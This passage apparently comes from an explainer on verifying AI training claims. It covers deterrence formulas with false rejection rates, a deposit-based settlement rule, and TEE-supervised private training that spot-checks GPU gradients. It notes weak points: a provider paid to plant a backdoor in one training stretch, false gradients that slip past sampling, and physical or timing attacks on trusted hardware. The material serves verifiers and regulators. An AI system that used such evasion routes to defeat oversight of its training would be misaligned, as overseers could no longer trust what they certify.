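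Deterrence is harder between states, because no authority can simply fine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists sanctions, export controls and military attacks among the possible responses, but these would hurt both sides, so a state might doubt that its rivals would carry them out.

### How false rejections weaken the incentive

An audit that sometimes rejects honest companies gives them less reason to stay honest. If the false rejection rate is η, honest companies pay an average penalty of ηF. Only the additional risk from cheating deters a company, so the condition becomes

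(p − η)F > (1 − p)G

Here p is the probability that the audit rejects a cheating company for any reason, including a false alarm. If an audit rejects 1% of cheating companies and no honest ones, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain from cheating to deter it. If the audit also rejects 0.5% of honest companies, the penalty must be more than 198 times the gain. If it rejects both at the same rate, no penalty can make honesty more profitable than cheating.

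*OVIG* includes a settlement rule based on the same idea. The customer sets aside the provider's fee, R, and the provider pays a deposit. If a committee rejects any of the stretches of training it checks, the provider loses the fee and an amount L from its deposit. Honest work pays better than cheating when

(p − η)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V

C is the cost of honest training, C′ is what the cheating provider spends, and V is any other benefit it gets from cheating successfully. The designers use 0.5% as a cautious value for η, and p must be higher than that for any deposit to work.

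Suppose the fee is $100,000 and honest training costs $80,000. The committee checks 25 of 500 stretches and recognizes any corrupt one it checks. A provider that skips the work in a tenth of the stretches saves $8,000, but the committee rejects it about 93% of the time. The risk of losing the fee deters this even without a deposit.

Suppose somebody offers the provider $1 million for a backdoor that requires changing only one stretch. The committee has a 5% chance of checking that stretch, so cheating raises the risk of rejection from 0.5% to about 5.5%. L has to be almost $19 million to deter the provider.

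With so much at stake, false rejections would cost an honest provider about $95,000 per job on average, nearly five times its $20,000 profit. The settlement rule makes honest work more profitable than cheating, but an honest provider would do better still to turn the job down.

A regulator can reduce this problem by investigating a rejection instead of penalizing it automatically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could first ask for clarification, then investigate further, and only later demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. This protects honest parties but also gives cheaters more chances to explain the evidence away.

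### Certificates from trusted hardware

Hardware that the company owns but should not be able to manipulate can also provide evidence. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor for running programs. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. The processor can use *remote attestation* to prove to an outsider which program is running there.

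Ge and colleagues use a TEE on a server's main processor to supervise private training on ordinary GPUs. Each training step works as follows:

1. The TEE tells the GPU which batch of data to use.
2. The GPU calculates a gradient for each example and shortens any that exceed a fixed length, which limits each person's influence on the model. It then sends the average to the TEE.
3. The TEE secretly decides whether to check the step. In the main tests, it did so with a probability of 10%, by repeating the GPU's calculation.
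4. The TEE adds the noise and updates its own copy of the weights. It then sends the GPU the random seed for the noise so that the GPU can make the same update.

The company cannot leave out the noise, because the TEE adds it and keeps the official copy of the weights. The company can still send false gradients, for example to steer the model toward one it has secretly trained without privacy protection. If a check exposes this, the TEE stops the training and issues no certificate. A certificate therefore means that every checked step was consistent with the declared procedure, within a tolerance for rounding. The regulator doesn't need to see the users' data.

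At a 10% checking rate, the TEE has a 99.5% chance of catching a company that sends 50 clearly false gradients, but only a 10% chance of catching one that sends a single false gradient. Ge and colleagues accept this because a few false gradients do little for a company that wants a more accurate model. In their tests, 50 false gradients improved performance by less than one point on five of six tasks, and by about 2.3 points on the sixth.

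The certificate gives good protection against a rational company that wants accuracy, but much less against a malicious one that wants to expose one person's data. Ge and colleagues give a formula for how much false gradients could weaken the privacy guarantee in the worst case. For 10,000 records and 10,000 training steps, a single false gradient could make the guarantee about 200 times weaker, and the TEE would miss it 90% of the time. Their attempts to improve the model's accuracy caused no measurable additional privacy leak, but they warn that this does not rule out attacks designed to cause one.

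The system also improves on the fixed tolerances in earlier replay checks, which let a cheat deviate slightly at every step. The TEE adds up the small differences it finds and stops training if the total exceeds a budget. For the GPT-2 models tested, this limits the total deviation that can pass as rounding to about the effect of nine or ten completely false gradients. The chance of exceeding that limit undetected is at most 5%.

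At most one in 1,000 honest runs should trigger a false alarm. Ge and colleagues tested this on a fresh run for only one model, and estimated a far lower risk. They give no such estimate for the GPT-2 models or the image classifier.

With a 10% checking rate, the supervision made training on language tasks 4.4% to 14.9% slower. Running all of the training inside the TEE would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of existing zero-knowledge proofs at more than 1,000 times, even for a model with 10 million weights.

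This efficiency depends on the regulator trusting the processor's maker, AMD in these tests, to have designed the processor properly and kept its secret keys safe. A company that obtained the keys for signing certificates could certify training that never took place. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that such hardware usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The company being checked could attempt such attacks because it has the machine in its own building. Ge and colleagues also leave some attacks out of their analysis, such as using the timing of the TEE's responses to predict which steps it will check.

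Past failures of security hardware are a reason for caution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, although the module had a high security certification. It also cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing and related technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair flaws in the hardware itself after sale, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

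A hardware certificate may suit a European regulator that wants to check how a medical software company trained its model. The company probably has no influence over AMD, and breaking the processor's protection might cost more than the company could gain. Between rival states, however, one may have authority over the chip maker, so the other has little reason to trust the chip maker's certificates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore consider dependence on a few manufacturers a liability for international agreements. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. For checks on states, *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends not relying on attestations from trusted hardware alone. Measurements from outside the chips, such as power use, are less precise but may be harder to manipulate.

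### Questions to ask about a guarantee

Before a regulator or customer relies on any guarantee about training, they should ask five questions.

1. **What exactly is the statement?** To show that a model is below the EU threshold, the statement has to include synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pre-training.
2. **Which provers does the guarantee cover?** If it covers only honest or semi-honest provers, a pass is no evidence against fraud. If it covers only rational ones, the verifier also needs to know what the designer thinks they want.
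3. **How often would the check miss the smallest deviation that matters?** A customer worried about skipped work might choose 1% of the steps. For a customer worried about a backdoor, it could be a single step.
4. **Which assumptions does the guarantee depend on?** They may concern cryptography, a chip maker, a network tap or the honesty of a committee. The verifier should also ask whether the prover could make any of them false.
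5. **How often do honest provers fail?** The answer should cover all the audits a prover will face, and the verifier should decide in advance what happens after a rejection. This is the only one of the five questions that a completeness error answers, and it does so for a single audit.
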